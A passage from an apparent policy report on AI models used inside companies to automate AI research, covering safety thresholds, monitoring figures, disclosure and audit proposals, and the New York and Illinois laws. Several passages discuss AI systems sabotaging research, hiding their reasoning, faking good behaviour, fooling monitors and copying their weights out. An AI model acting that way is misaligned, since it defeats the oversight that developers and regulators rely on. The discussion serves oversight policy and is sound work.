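| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Tighten security |
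| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical": full automation, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Add safeguards during development |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | Strengthen security and make a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress well above historical rates, or full automation of a research team's work | Review a safety case before large-scale internal deployment |
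| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Make models harder to steal and monitor its own AI development |

A twofold acceleration reaches Anthropic's 2026 threshold but falls far short of the fivefold acceleration OpenAI set for "critical", so it could trigger new safeguards at Anthropic while leaving OpenAI's rules unchanged. OpenAI did not say in its September post which level its research intern had reached.

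Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to what METR and Apollo asked for in 2025, because if the sample model met the threshold, the company would have to complete its review before giving the model to researchers on a large scale. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "high" level could do four months of AI research under tighter security but without most other safeguards, which apply to release. Anthropic's 2025 policy applied its deployment safeguards to employees as well as customers, but those safeguards mainly had to prevent misuse.

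In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes Anthropic's 2026 safeguards as steps the company plans to take by the time it reaches the threshold. A company that started monitoring only after recognising the doubling would start late, because the benchmark evidence takes months to accumulate.

Companies' practices varied as much as their written rules. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published survey answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai as part of its AI Safety Index. The institute had asked whether outside safety tests took place before or after "broad internal deployment". One company answered that the tests had finished only after deployment, and another that they had finished before it. A third answer was that the tests for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances)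 had taken place before deployment.

One company had no formal requirements for managing the risks of internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. OpenAI replied that models at the "critical" level would need extra safeguards during development whether or not it released them, and that it had no such models. None of the listed answers included analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, which was one of the options. The institute relied on what companies chose to tell it, though a company has little reason to claim falsely that it has no formal rules.

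OpenAI's "critical" clause became relevant within nine months, when early evidence on 7 August 2026 suggested that its Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. The company moved work on the model into more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the drop, which implies that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total beforehand.

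This restricted a model that customers could not yet use, but it hardly reduced the total amount of training. A rule that applies to one dangerous model may make that model safer without slowing research. A legislature that wanted to slow research would also have to restrict computing power.

In September, Anthropic disclosed that it was running about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform and that an automated monitor checked every action before allowing it. In August the monitor blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

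This is far more monitoring than any company had reported in the 2025 survey. But no one can tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitor catches. Because nearly all the checking is automated, a person might never notice an agent that learned to fool the monitor.

### The targets in policy debates

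Kwon and Casper's paper is the clearest example of using OpenAI's dates as a reason for policy. They cite both targets to show that companies have strong incentives to use their best models internally, then ask when the law should apply to such use. Altman announced the targets too late for them to influence the EU's code or SB 53.

Other policy writing considers the prospect of automated research without depending on when it arrives. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research if companies succeed in substantially or fully automating it. Above a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources into applications or into making automated research safer. This proposal has an advantage over a law built around a date because it still works if OpenAI misses its 2028 target.

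The companies have also cited their own progress in arguing for regulation. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic planned to raise the subject with lawmakers in the months after its June essay, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In a September essay, Amodei called for regulation and a wider slowdown, and put AI building AI first among his concerns. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

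A legislator could reasonably use the companies' figures to justify a duty to disclose, because OpenAI and Anthropic separately report a large rise in the use of agents for research and both volunteer reasons to discount their own numbers. But the figures are a poor basis for a legal limit while each company chooses what to count and who does the rating. A large productivity gain impresses investors, while a speed-up just below a factor of 2 keeps Anthropic under its own threshold, so the figures could be biased upward or downward. Independent metrics, such as those proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), would help only if someone outside the company could also check the data, including results from unreleased models.

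## Policy research on automated AI research, January to October 2026

The policy reports of 2025 had argued for disclosure in fairly general terms. During 2026, researchers outside the companies worked out what a developer should measure, what it should report and when. Their proposals included formulas, deadlines and lists of questions. By October, they also included a pass-or-fail oral examination for a company's researchers.

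### The CSET workshop

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought experts together to discuss automating AI research. In January, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *When AI Builds AI*. Several of the authors had already written about the dangers. Ashwin Acharya had co-written the IAPS report on securing internal models, and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, works on AI control, which covers methods for limiting what an untrustworthy model can do.

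The report opens with a disagreement over the growing use of AI in research. Some observers think it shows that full automation is coming, and that people may then lose their ability to understand and control AI. Others see the tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

The two views differ over what happens to the work that AI does not do, so counting how much code AI writes will not settle the disagreement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), citing the workshop report, says that people may remain essential for setting the direction of research. As long as they do, a company could automate most tasks and still employ at least as many researchers as before. A second assumption concerns computing power for experiments, which Aschenbrenner had considered the most important bottleneck.

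Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* later built on CSET's findings to propose transparency in five areas, including each company's progress towards automating its research and any incidents that occur in the process.

### Three gaps in the law

Also in January, Kwon and Casper compared how internal deployment is treated under the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps.

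The first gap is that a law may leave unclear whether internal use triggers its duties. The second is that laws tend to require assessments at fixed moments, while an internal model can change every day. If daily fine-tuning made a model 1 per cent faster at some research task each day, no single change would look important, but after 60 days the model would be about 82 per cent faster. The third is that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

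| | Does it cover internal use? | When must the company look again? | What does the regulator see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, within untested limits | When the company judges a change material | A general framework, and detailed reports once a model counts as on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | At regular intervals, and when its own criteria say so | Confidential summaries and incident reports |
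| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same | The same, plus a register of developers |
| Senate bill | Developers must take part, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to release | Before release | Code, data and model weights, on request |

The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of the texts. For the second gap, they cite a clause in both state laws that requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Each company therefore sets its own threshold. The regular summaries are a weaker safeguard than Kwon and Casper suggest. They call the summaries quarterly, but SB 53 also allows "another reasonable schedule".

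Kwon and Casper argue that the third gap exists because oversight of internal models is circular. A regulator needs facts about a model's training and use to show that the law applies, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. The argument combines three claims, and the legal texts support some of them better than others.

The weakest claim is that regulators do not know which companies to ask. Very few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and New York requires large developers to register, so an official could quickly write to every plausible company.

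The claim that regulators do not know which models exist is stronger, but how well it holds depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, the duty to notify the Commission should reveal any large model that a company plans to sell there. California has no such duty, and a company's summary there could describe the risks of its internal use without listing the models.

The legal texts best support the claim that regulators cannot check what they receive. Both state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither provides a way to verify the summaries. A state's attorney general can usually demand documents when investigating a suspected violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one. Kwon and Casper conclude that whistleblowers may be the only reliable source of such a reason.

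Kwon and Casper map possible remedies without endorsing any. One would base legal duties on what a model does, such as working on sensitive infrastructure, whatever the company calls the work. Another would count the computing power that staff use to run a model and apply the duties once the total passes a limit. This would supply the unit of measurement that comparisons with chemicals and pesticides lacked. A few researchers trying out the sample model for a week would stay below the limit. Thousands of copies rewriting training code would soon pass it, but so would thousands of copies drafting press releases. Kwon and Casper accept that such a limit might track risk poorly, but a regulator could check computing use more easily than a company's description of its own work.

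### Fourteen measures

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, wanted better data before anyone chose a limit. Their paper, published in March, proposes 14 measures in four groups:

- **Experiments:** how well models do research tasks, alone or with people; whether oversight systems catch a model told to sabotage research; how often models misbehave in tests; and how much less computing a given result needs each year.
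- **Surveys:** how much staff think AI helps them, and what part AI plays in major decisions such as starting a training run.
- **Operations:** how researchers spend their time, how many defects get past review, and how often AI systems try to subvert real work.
- **Organisation:** the number of researchers, the uses of computing power, its share of research spending, and the actions that AI systems may take without approval.

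Together these should show the extent of automation and its effects on the pace of AI progress and on oversight. For oversight, Chan and colleagues are most concerned with the gap between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work to check, but it can also narrow it, because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously without objection.

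In an example with invented figures, the company behind the sample model spends $1 billion on research in one year, including $600 million on computing. The next year it spends $1.6 billion, including $1.2 billion on computing.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Another explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | 60% | 75% | Dearer chips or a larger training run |
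| Share of that computing that runs AI for the company's own staff | 5% | 20% | Wasteful agents |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Halved | Quartered | Better data |
| Human review time per AI-written change | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | Better tools for reviewers |
| Changes with defects that reviewers missed | 2% | 3% | Better detection afterwards |

The first two rows concern the extent of automation. Computing's share of spending could have risen for many reasons, but the second row makes automation a more likely explanation. If prices stayed the same, the company ran about eight times as much AI for its own staff as before.

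The third row measures progress by how much computing the company needs to get the same result. The company halved that amount once in the first year and twice in the second, so the pace of progress doubled by this measure. The measure does not show whether AI caused the speedup or whether the company's best possible score has improved.

The last two rows concern oversight. In the first year, AI wrote 10,000 changes to the company's code each month, and staff spent 5,000 hours reviewing them. In the second year it wrote 40,000 a month, and the review hours stayed the same. Missed defects rose from 200 a month to 1,200. Missed defects per change rose by only half, so a company that reported only that rate would make the problem look much smaller.

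A sensible manager would worry about these figures but couldn't determine from them whether 1,200 missed defects a month is too many, or whether the company should slow down, hire reviewers or build better automatic checks. Chan and colleagues don't set a level that would require action.

They also admit that many of the measures lag behind events and that one important change might barely show up. While people still do the last tenth of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. Automating that tenth would remove the limit but raise the measured extent of automation by only ten percentage points.

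AI might also speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to compare the two, for example by asking whether safety teams gain as much from AI as the teams that train new models do. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September covered the extent of automation much better than this comparison.

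Companies would collect most of the data. Governments would set up confidential reporting that gives priority to AI's part in major decisions, attempts at subversion, and spending on computing. They would perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Non-profit groups could estimate staff numbers and computing from public sources. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Publishing only industry-wide totals would protect trade secrets but make one company's understatement harder to notice.

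### What to disclose, and the risks of disclosing it

A 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues focuses on describing the models that carry out AI research rather than on measuring automation. It sorts information about these models into four categories and considers why a company might refuse to provide each.

| Category | Example of a question | Risk of answering | Proposed answer to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
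| Capabilities | How do the model's abilities differ from those of public models? | Reveals strategy and may spur rivals on | Tell regulators first, and publish summaries or publish later |
| Usage | Does the model usually work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Exposes working methods and invites criticism | Publish the kinds of task, and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether the model can fool its monitors? | Shows attackers the weak points | Publish how training shapes behaviour, but share specific safeguards securely |
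| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, and who has access? | Exposes poor rules and discourages self-criticism | Let outsiders review the rules in confidence |

The answers on trade secrets and security are mostly convincing. Banks and drug companies already give auditors and regulators sensitive documents, and outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix.

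The answer to concerns about reputation is weaker. Confidentiality protects a company from bad press, but not from a regulator who dislikes what the documents contain. Charnock and colleagues concede this but reply that finding problems early is in the company's interest. That is less true when the problem is a risky practice that speeds up research than when it is a fault the company wants to fix.

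They would start with four questions that they think offer a lot of benefit with little downside. What concerning behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond? How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards are in place? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question would improve the most on existing law, because a company that has to give a percentage can't be as vague as the EU's code allows. The company might still count a ten-second glance as a review, which is presumably why the question also covers methods.

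Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. These separate reports would also cover work unrelated to any release, which the documents accompanying new models can easily omit.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead. SB 53 makes companies publish a framework, they argue, and regulators can use that written record if a claim later proves false. This seems too optimistic. A written record deters false claims only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and outsiders see very little of internal use. METR's examination of internal models at four companies, which Charnock and colleagues offer as an example of better oversight, is a stronger reason for confidence, though it required the companies' consent.

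### One report for three laws

In April, Delaney and colleagues published a reporting standard through IAPS that is closer to a form a company could fill in. Companies would use it to report whether a misbehaving AI system or a rogue employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The harms it covers are sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse, and the escape or theft of a model's weights.

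| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Skill at research and hacking; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems unwatched; past misbehaviour | Permissions; monitoring; tests in which models try to beat the controls |
| Employee or contractor | Extra help with weapons or hacking compared with public models | Background checks; past security violations | Number of people with access; logging; limits on copying weights |

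The company would use this evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that its internal use is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments from opportunity depend on controls that a very capable model might get around. They think safety will rest mostly on motive in the long run, which is the hardest of the three to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

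Some of the standard's indicators are precise. For example, a company that uses one AI system to monitor another should report what fraction of known bad actions the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic's September figures on blocked actions included neither rate. The standard also asks a company to present the strongest arguments against its conclusion and to explain any evidence it leaves out.

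A company would report on an internal system if it were riskier than anything the company had released. If a change undermined the previous safety case, an update would be due within 14 days. Otherwise, the next report would be due three months after the last one.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the difference this could make. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. If the model's abilities had undermined the earlier safety case on its first day of use, a regulator would have received a new safety case by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. Staff could still have used the model for two weeks before the regulator received anything.

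One document could serve California, New York and the EU because the state laws and the EU's code require overlapping information about risks from internal use. The code also requires protection against insiders and models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company could prepare the evidence once, send it to each authority and publish a redacted summary. The part about employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a list of the checks on staff would help a spy avoid them.

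Delaney and colleagues somewhat overstate the law when they write that companies must produce "internal use risk reports", since SB 53 requires only summaries and the EU's detailed report may not be due until a model is released. The three regimes also cover different systems. The standard covers a system if it is riskier than the company's public ones, while coverage under SB 53 depends on the number of operations used in training, so a company might still have to send California a brief report on a model that the standard leaves out. The standard allows for this in a footnote. The standard is best read as a proposal for good practice that would also satisfy the law.

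The standard is narrower than the warnings of 2025 in two ways. First, it mostly leaves out outside hackers, on the grounds that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. Delaney's earlier work with Acharya had stressed that an internal model is more worth stealing, which remains a reason for concern even if the theft is no easier. Second, the standard has no heading for a company's leaders using a secret model to gather power, although those leaders would approve the report.

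The test of acceptable risk could also cause problems. A company has to show that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This is reasonable while public models are fairly safe, but if a rival released a dangerous model, the same internal use would become easier to justify without becoming any safer. Charnock and colleagues worry about a similar argument, in which a company defends its poor rules by pointing to a competitor's worse ones.

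### An examination for researchers

By October, companies were publishing far more about automated research than they had in January. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) objected that although OpenAI and Anthropic had reported on productivity, the work of AI agents and how often people intervened, neither had said what values of these measures would trigger a limit. They asked about the 14 measures from Chan and colleagues, "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?"

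The complaint is fair for those measures. Anthropic's safety framework does require better security and more monitoring if the pace of progress doubles, but it does not limit the research itself.

A survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger suggests that choosing a good trigger is difficult. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

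Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of trigger, based on whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. An auditor picks a contribution, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the team. The auditor then calls a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, where the researchers have to explain the design, the code and the decisions behind the contribution. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. It is enough if someone on the team understands each important part.

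The team passes the audit, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions usually stay in place during the appeal. If the sample model's developer failed an audit in the second month over a change that had shaped the model, staff could have to stop using it for the rest of the four months.

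A company would not need many audits to find a widespread problem. If a fraction f of contributions would fail and the auditor picks n at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25 per cent of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the chance is still about 58 per cent. A single failure is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is poor evidence of how common the problem is.

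Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, looking for evidence that people are paying less attention. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

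On a rough calculation, the larger volume of code seems to explain much of this fall. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would drop to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. Reviewers may be working as hard as before but have more to read. Each line still gets less attention, which supports the worry about oversight. The link to AI is less certain, because comments also fell sharply on changes with no sign of AI, though some of those probably involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. Public projects may also differ a good deal from work inside a leading company.

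Whether the audits would reduce the risk depends on how much human understanding protects against it. Understanding should help with accidental flaws and careless delegation. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. Understanding protects less against a model that deliberately hides sabotage, since a team could explain the design well and still miss one malicious line. Bodkin and colleagues therefore present the audits as a complement to AI control.

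Auditors who rely on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail its teams, and researchers might cram before the meeting. To address this, Bodkin and colleagues propose selecting auditors independently, giving short notice and promising that no individual will suffer for a failure. That promise may be hard to keep when a failed audit delays a major model. Nobody has yet tried the method inside a leading company, and the pilot they suggest would have no power to stop work. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which would make a pilot possible, but neither promise included testing what staff understand.

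### Who learns of a problem, and who has to act

The proposals differ less in the facts they ask for than in what they would have anyone do with them.

| Proposal | Who receives the information | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Casper | Mainly regulators | Depends on the option: inspection, fines or a block on releases |
| Chan and colleagues | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Nothing automatic |
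| Charnock and colleagues | The public in outline, regulators and trusted outsiders in detail | Nothing automatic |
| Delaney and colleagues | Regulators, with a redacted summary for the public | The company must renew its safety case if the risk rises |
| Bodkin and colleagues | The team, company leaders and whoever oversees them, possibly a regulator | After a failure, affected releases and internal use pause |

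It makes sense to begin with proposals under which reports trigger no set response. Companies have less to lose by answering honestly when no penalty depends on the answer, and regulators need to see normal figures before they can recognise alarming ones. But under most of these schemes, a regulator who received an alarming report would have no agreed next step. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is not sufficient and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

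The proposals could be used together. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring review time, and an auditor could use a sharp fall in it to decide which team to examine. The auditor's findings could then go into the safety case as evidence about opportunity, because a team that doesn't understand its own code is unlikely to notice what a model has done to it.

California's SB 53 could make the audits binding. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to write the audit rules into their safety frameworks, and the law penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework. A large developer that committed in its framework to pausing after a failed audit would then have to do so. It would also take on a legal risk that its rivals could avoid by leaving the commitment out.

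## New York's RAISE Act amendments and the Illinois audit law, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, almost four weeks before the phrase "internal use" first appeared in California's SB 53. The New York bill did not use that phrase, but its definition of "deploy" covered much of what a company did with its own models. Governor Kathy Hochul then had most of the text replaced with California's, so New York has tried two different ways of regulating internal use.

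### The text passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (March 2025), required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Amendments removed both provisions before the vote. Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

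The version of the RAISE Act that passed, as printed by the New York State Senate, defined "deploy" as either "to use a frontier model" or to make one available to others. The definition excluded use for training or developing "the frontier model", evaluating that model or other frontier models, and complying with the law.

The exclusion for evaluation covered work on other models, but the exclusion for development covered only work on the model itself. Researchers who used the sample model to write training code for its successor would therefore have been deploying it from the first day, while using it to improve itself or to grade its successor's test answers would not have counted as deployment. A company that kept retraining a single model could have argued that nearly all its research was development of that model. The March version had excluded use for training or development only if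 it was "reasonably necessary", and dropping that condition made the argument easier.

Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes a model committed on its own. Because "deploy" included "use", the ban could have stopped the company's own researchers from using a dangerous model.

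The protocol also had to describe how the company would test whether a model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such reference to automated AI research. The March version had almost the same wording a month before Apollo Research published its report on internal deployment, so New York cannot have taken the wording from that report. METR's post came two months before the March version, but the timing alone doesn't show that New York drew on it. California's vetoed SB 1047 had already covered a developer's own use of its models in 2024.

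According to MultiState, Bores set out four aims for the bill in a memo: companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. None is specifically about internal use, so the broad definition of "deploy" may have been careful drafting more than a response to the debate about unreleased models.

### The governor's rewrite

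A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon change it through a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that was nearly word for word SB 53. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused.

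Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. She objected in her approval message that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Her complaint was fair as applied to the ban on "unreasonable" risk, but the replacement text is hardly more specific about internal use, since it adopts California's undefined phrase "use it extensively internally".

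*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests another likely reason is that California's approach seemed less vulnerable to industry opposition.

The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, slightly stricter wording for safety frameworks and a new state office to oversee the law. They lost the ban on deploying unsafe models and a test that would have identified large developers by computing spending instead of revenue.

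The amendment reached the Assembly on 6 January 2026 and the Senate two days later. It cleared the legislature on 11 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment moved the law's start to 1 January 2027. Under the June text, the law was to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it was signed, so read literally, the stricter version was in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it.

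### What New York copied and what it changed

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits "deploy" to making a model available to third parties and covers internal use separately, mostly in California's words. Its framework clause on internal use keeps the phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which SB 53 had taken from California's working group. The copied wording is strong evidence of California's influence, and Phillips-Robins and Singer also found that New York had copied much of the California law directly.

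New York seems to have made a mistake when it copied California's law. New York exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from its public records law, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California puts the summaries and the framework in the same section. A court would probably read New York's exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist could test this with a records request.

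New York did change several of the provisions that apply to internal use:

- **The framework:** companies must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California asks how they "approach" it. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference.
- **The summaries:** companies send them every three months, as in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule. In California a company only has to communicate a "reasonable" one.
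- **Incidents:** companies have 72 hours to report, starting when they have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days. Both states ask whether internal use was involved.
- **The regulator:** reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for and which can make rules.

The office's power to make rules could matter most. It could probably define "extensively", which no California agency is assigned to do. It may also add reporting requirements, so it could perhaps make a company tell the state when staff start using a new model. From 2028, the office's annual report may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which would allow it to publish how many companies had sent internal-use summaries.

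But it will do these things only if it chooses to. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither state's law specifies how officials should analyse reports on internal deployment.

Large developers must also register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must list their owners, addresses and contacts, but not their models. The office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day. Over the sample model's four months of staff use, that comes to about $120,000, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

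### Whether internal coverage became stronger

Both sponsors presented the final law as an advance on California's SB 53. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". O'Donnell & Associates, which lobbied for the bill on behalf of the Secure AI Project, wrote in its *Monday Morning Memo* that the law was a historic win for its client.

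The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the alignment with California because it gave companies working in several states clearer expectations. None of these statements singled out internal use.

The sponsors' claim is fairly well supported when the amended law is compared with California's, but less so when it is compared with their own June bill. The June text could have stopped a company from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the amended text, the company only has to describe how it handles the risk, follow its own description and send summaries. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each one after that.

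The June text had serious weaknesses too. It required no regular reports on internal use, so the attorney general would have had trouble discovering that a company was breaking the ban. The exclusion for development would also have invited a lawsuit over where work on one model ends and work on the next begins. The amended law avoids that dispute by naming internal use, and it gives the state regular information.

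The coverage of internal deployment therefore restricts companies less than before but provides more information. The loss seems larger than the gain, because the state now has no clear power to act on an alarming summary if the company has followed its own framework.

The narrower coverage matters more for internal deployment than for products on sale. The June text applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Under the amendments, the framework and summary duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up that used its models only for its own research and sold nothing would be exempt from those duties, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would still have to report critical incidents.

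The June text also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a large model's output trains a smaller one with similar abilities. A company could make such a model specifically to automate research. The amended law covers a distilled model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

### Four months of staff use in New York

Suppose researchers in a New York office use the sample model throughout its four months in-house.

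| Event | California | New York, June 2025 text | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model | The company must already have a framework | The company must have published its protocol and put safeguards in place; no use if the risk is unreasonable | The company must have a framework and have registered |
| Staff use continues | Summaries on a "reasonable" schedule the company communicates | No regular reports | Summaries every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule |
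| Someone steals the weights, but nobody is hurt | No incident report | Report within 72 hours if this shows a greater risk of critical harm | No incident report |
| The model deceives its monitors, raising catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours if this shows a greater risk of critical harm | Report within 72 hours |
| Release | Transparency report | The protocol is already public | Transparency report |

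Under the amended law, the New York office should receive at least one summary during the four months if the company has assessed its internal use. A company would need the office's consent to report only once a year. In California, annual reporting could leave the state without a summary until after the release.

The shorter incident-reporting deadline would also help. If the company realised on the first of the month that the model had been deceiving its monitors, it would have to tell New York by the fourth and California by the sixteenth. An agent working around the clock could do a lot in those 12 days, though the deadline does not shorten the time before anyone notices the deception.

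The advantage depends on where staff use the model. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. If the company trained the sample model elsewhere and kept it out of its New York office, the RAISE Act might not cover the model until release. Similarly, the EU AI Act's coverage may depend on whether researchers in Dublin have access to the model.

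New York also copied California's requirement for a transparency report, so its law is similarly unclear about what a company must publish when it releases a model. Gluck interprets the requirement as including a public summary of internal-use assessments.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Senate replaced the entire text of an existing bill and passed the new version on 21 May, and the legislature adopted it eight days later. The Daily Herald described the bill as modelled on the California and New York laws.

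The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same framework clauses on internal use as California's law. Its rules on summaries and incidents are closer to New York's. The state must agree to the reporting schedule for summaries, and companies must report incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois law doesn't require companies to have a framework until 1 January 2028, a year after New York's law takes effect.

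The main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, also starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Both states require companies to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

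Most of the Illinois audit clause closely matches the one that New York dropped in 2025. Both require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" and require the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The Illinois drafters could have copied New York's March version or an earlier text that both followed. A separate Illinois House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers.

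The audit covers internal use. It checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which include the framework clauses on internal use, the duty to comply with the framework and the duty to send internal-use summaries. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering the section on frameworks. Even if that meant the framework alone, the audit would include internal use, which the framework must address. Incident reports are in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident.

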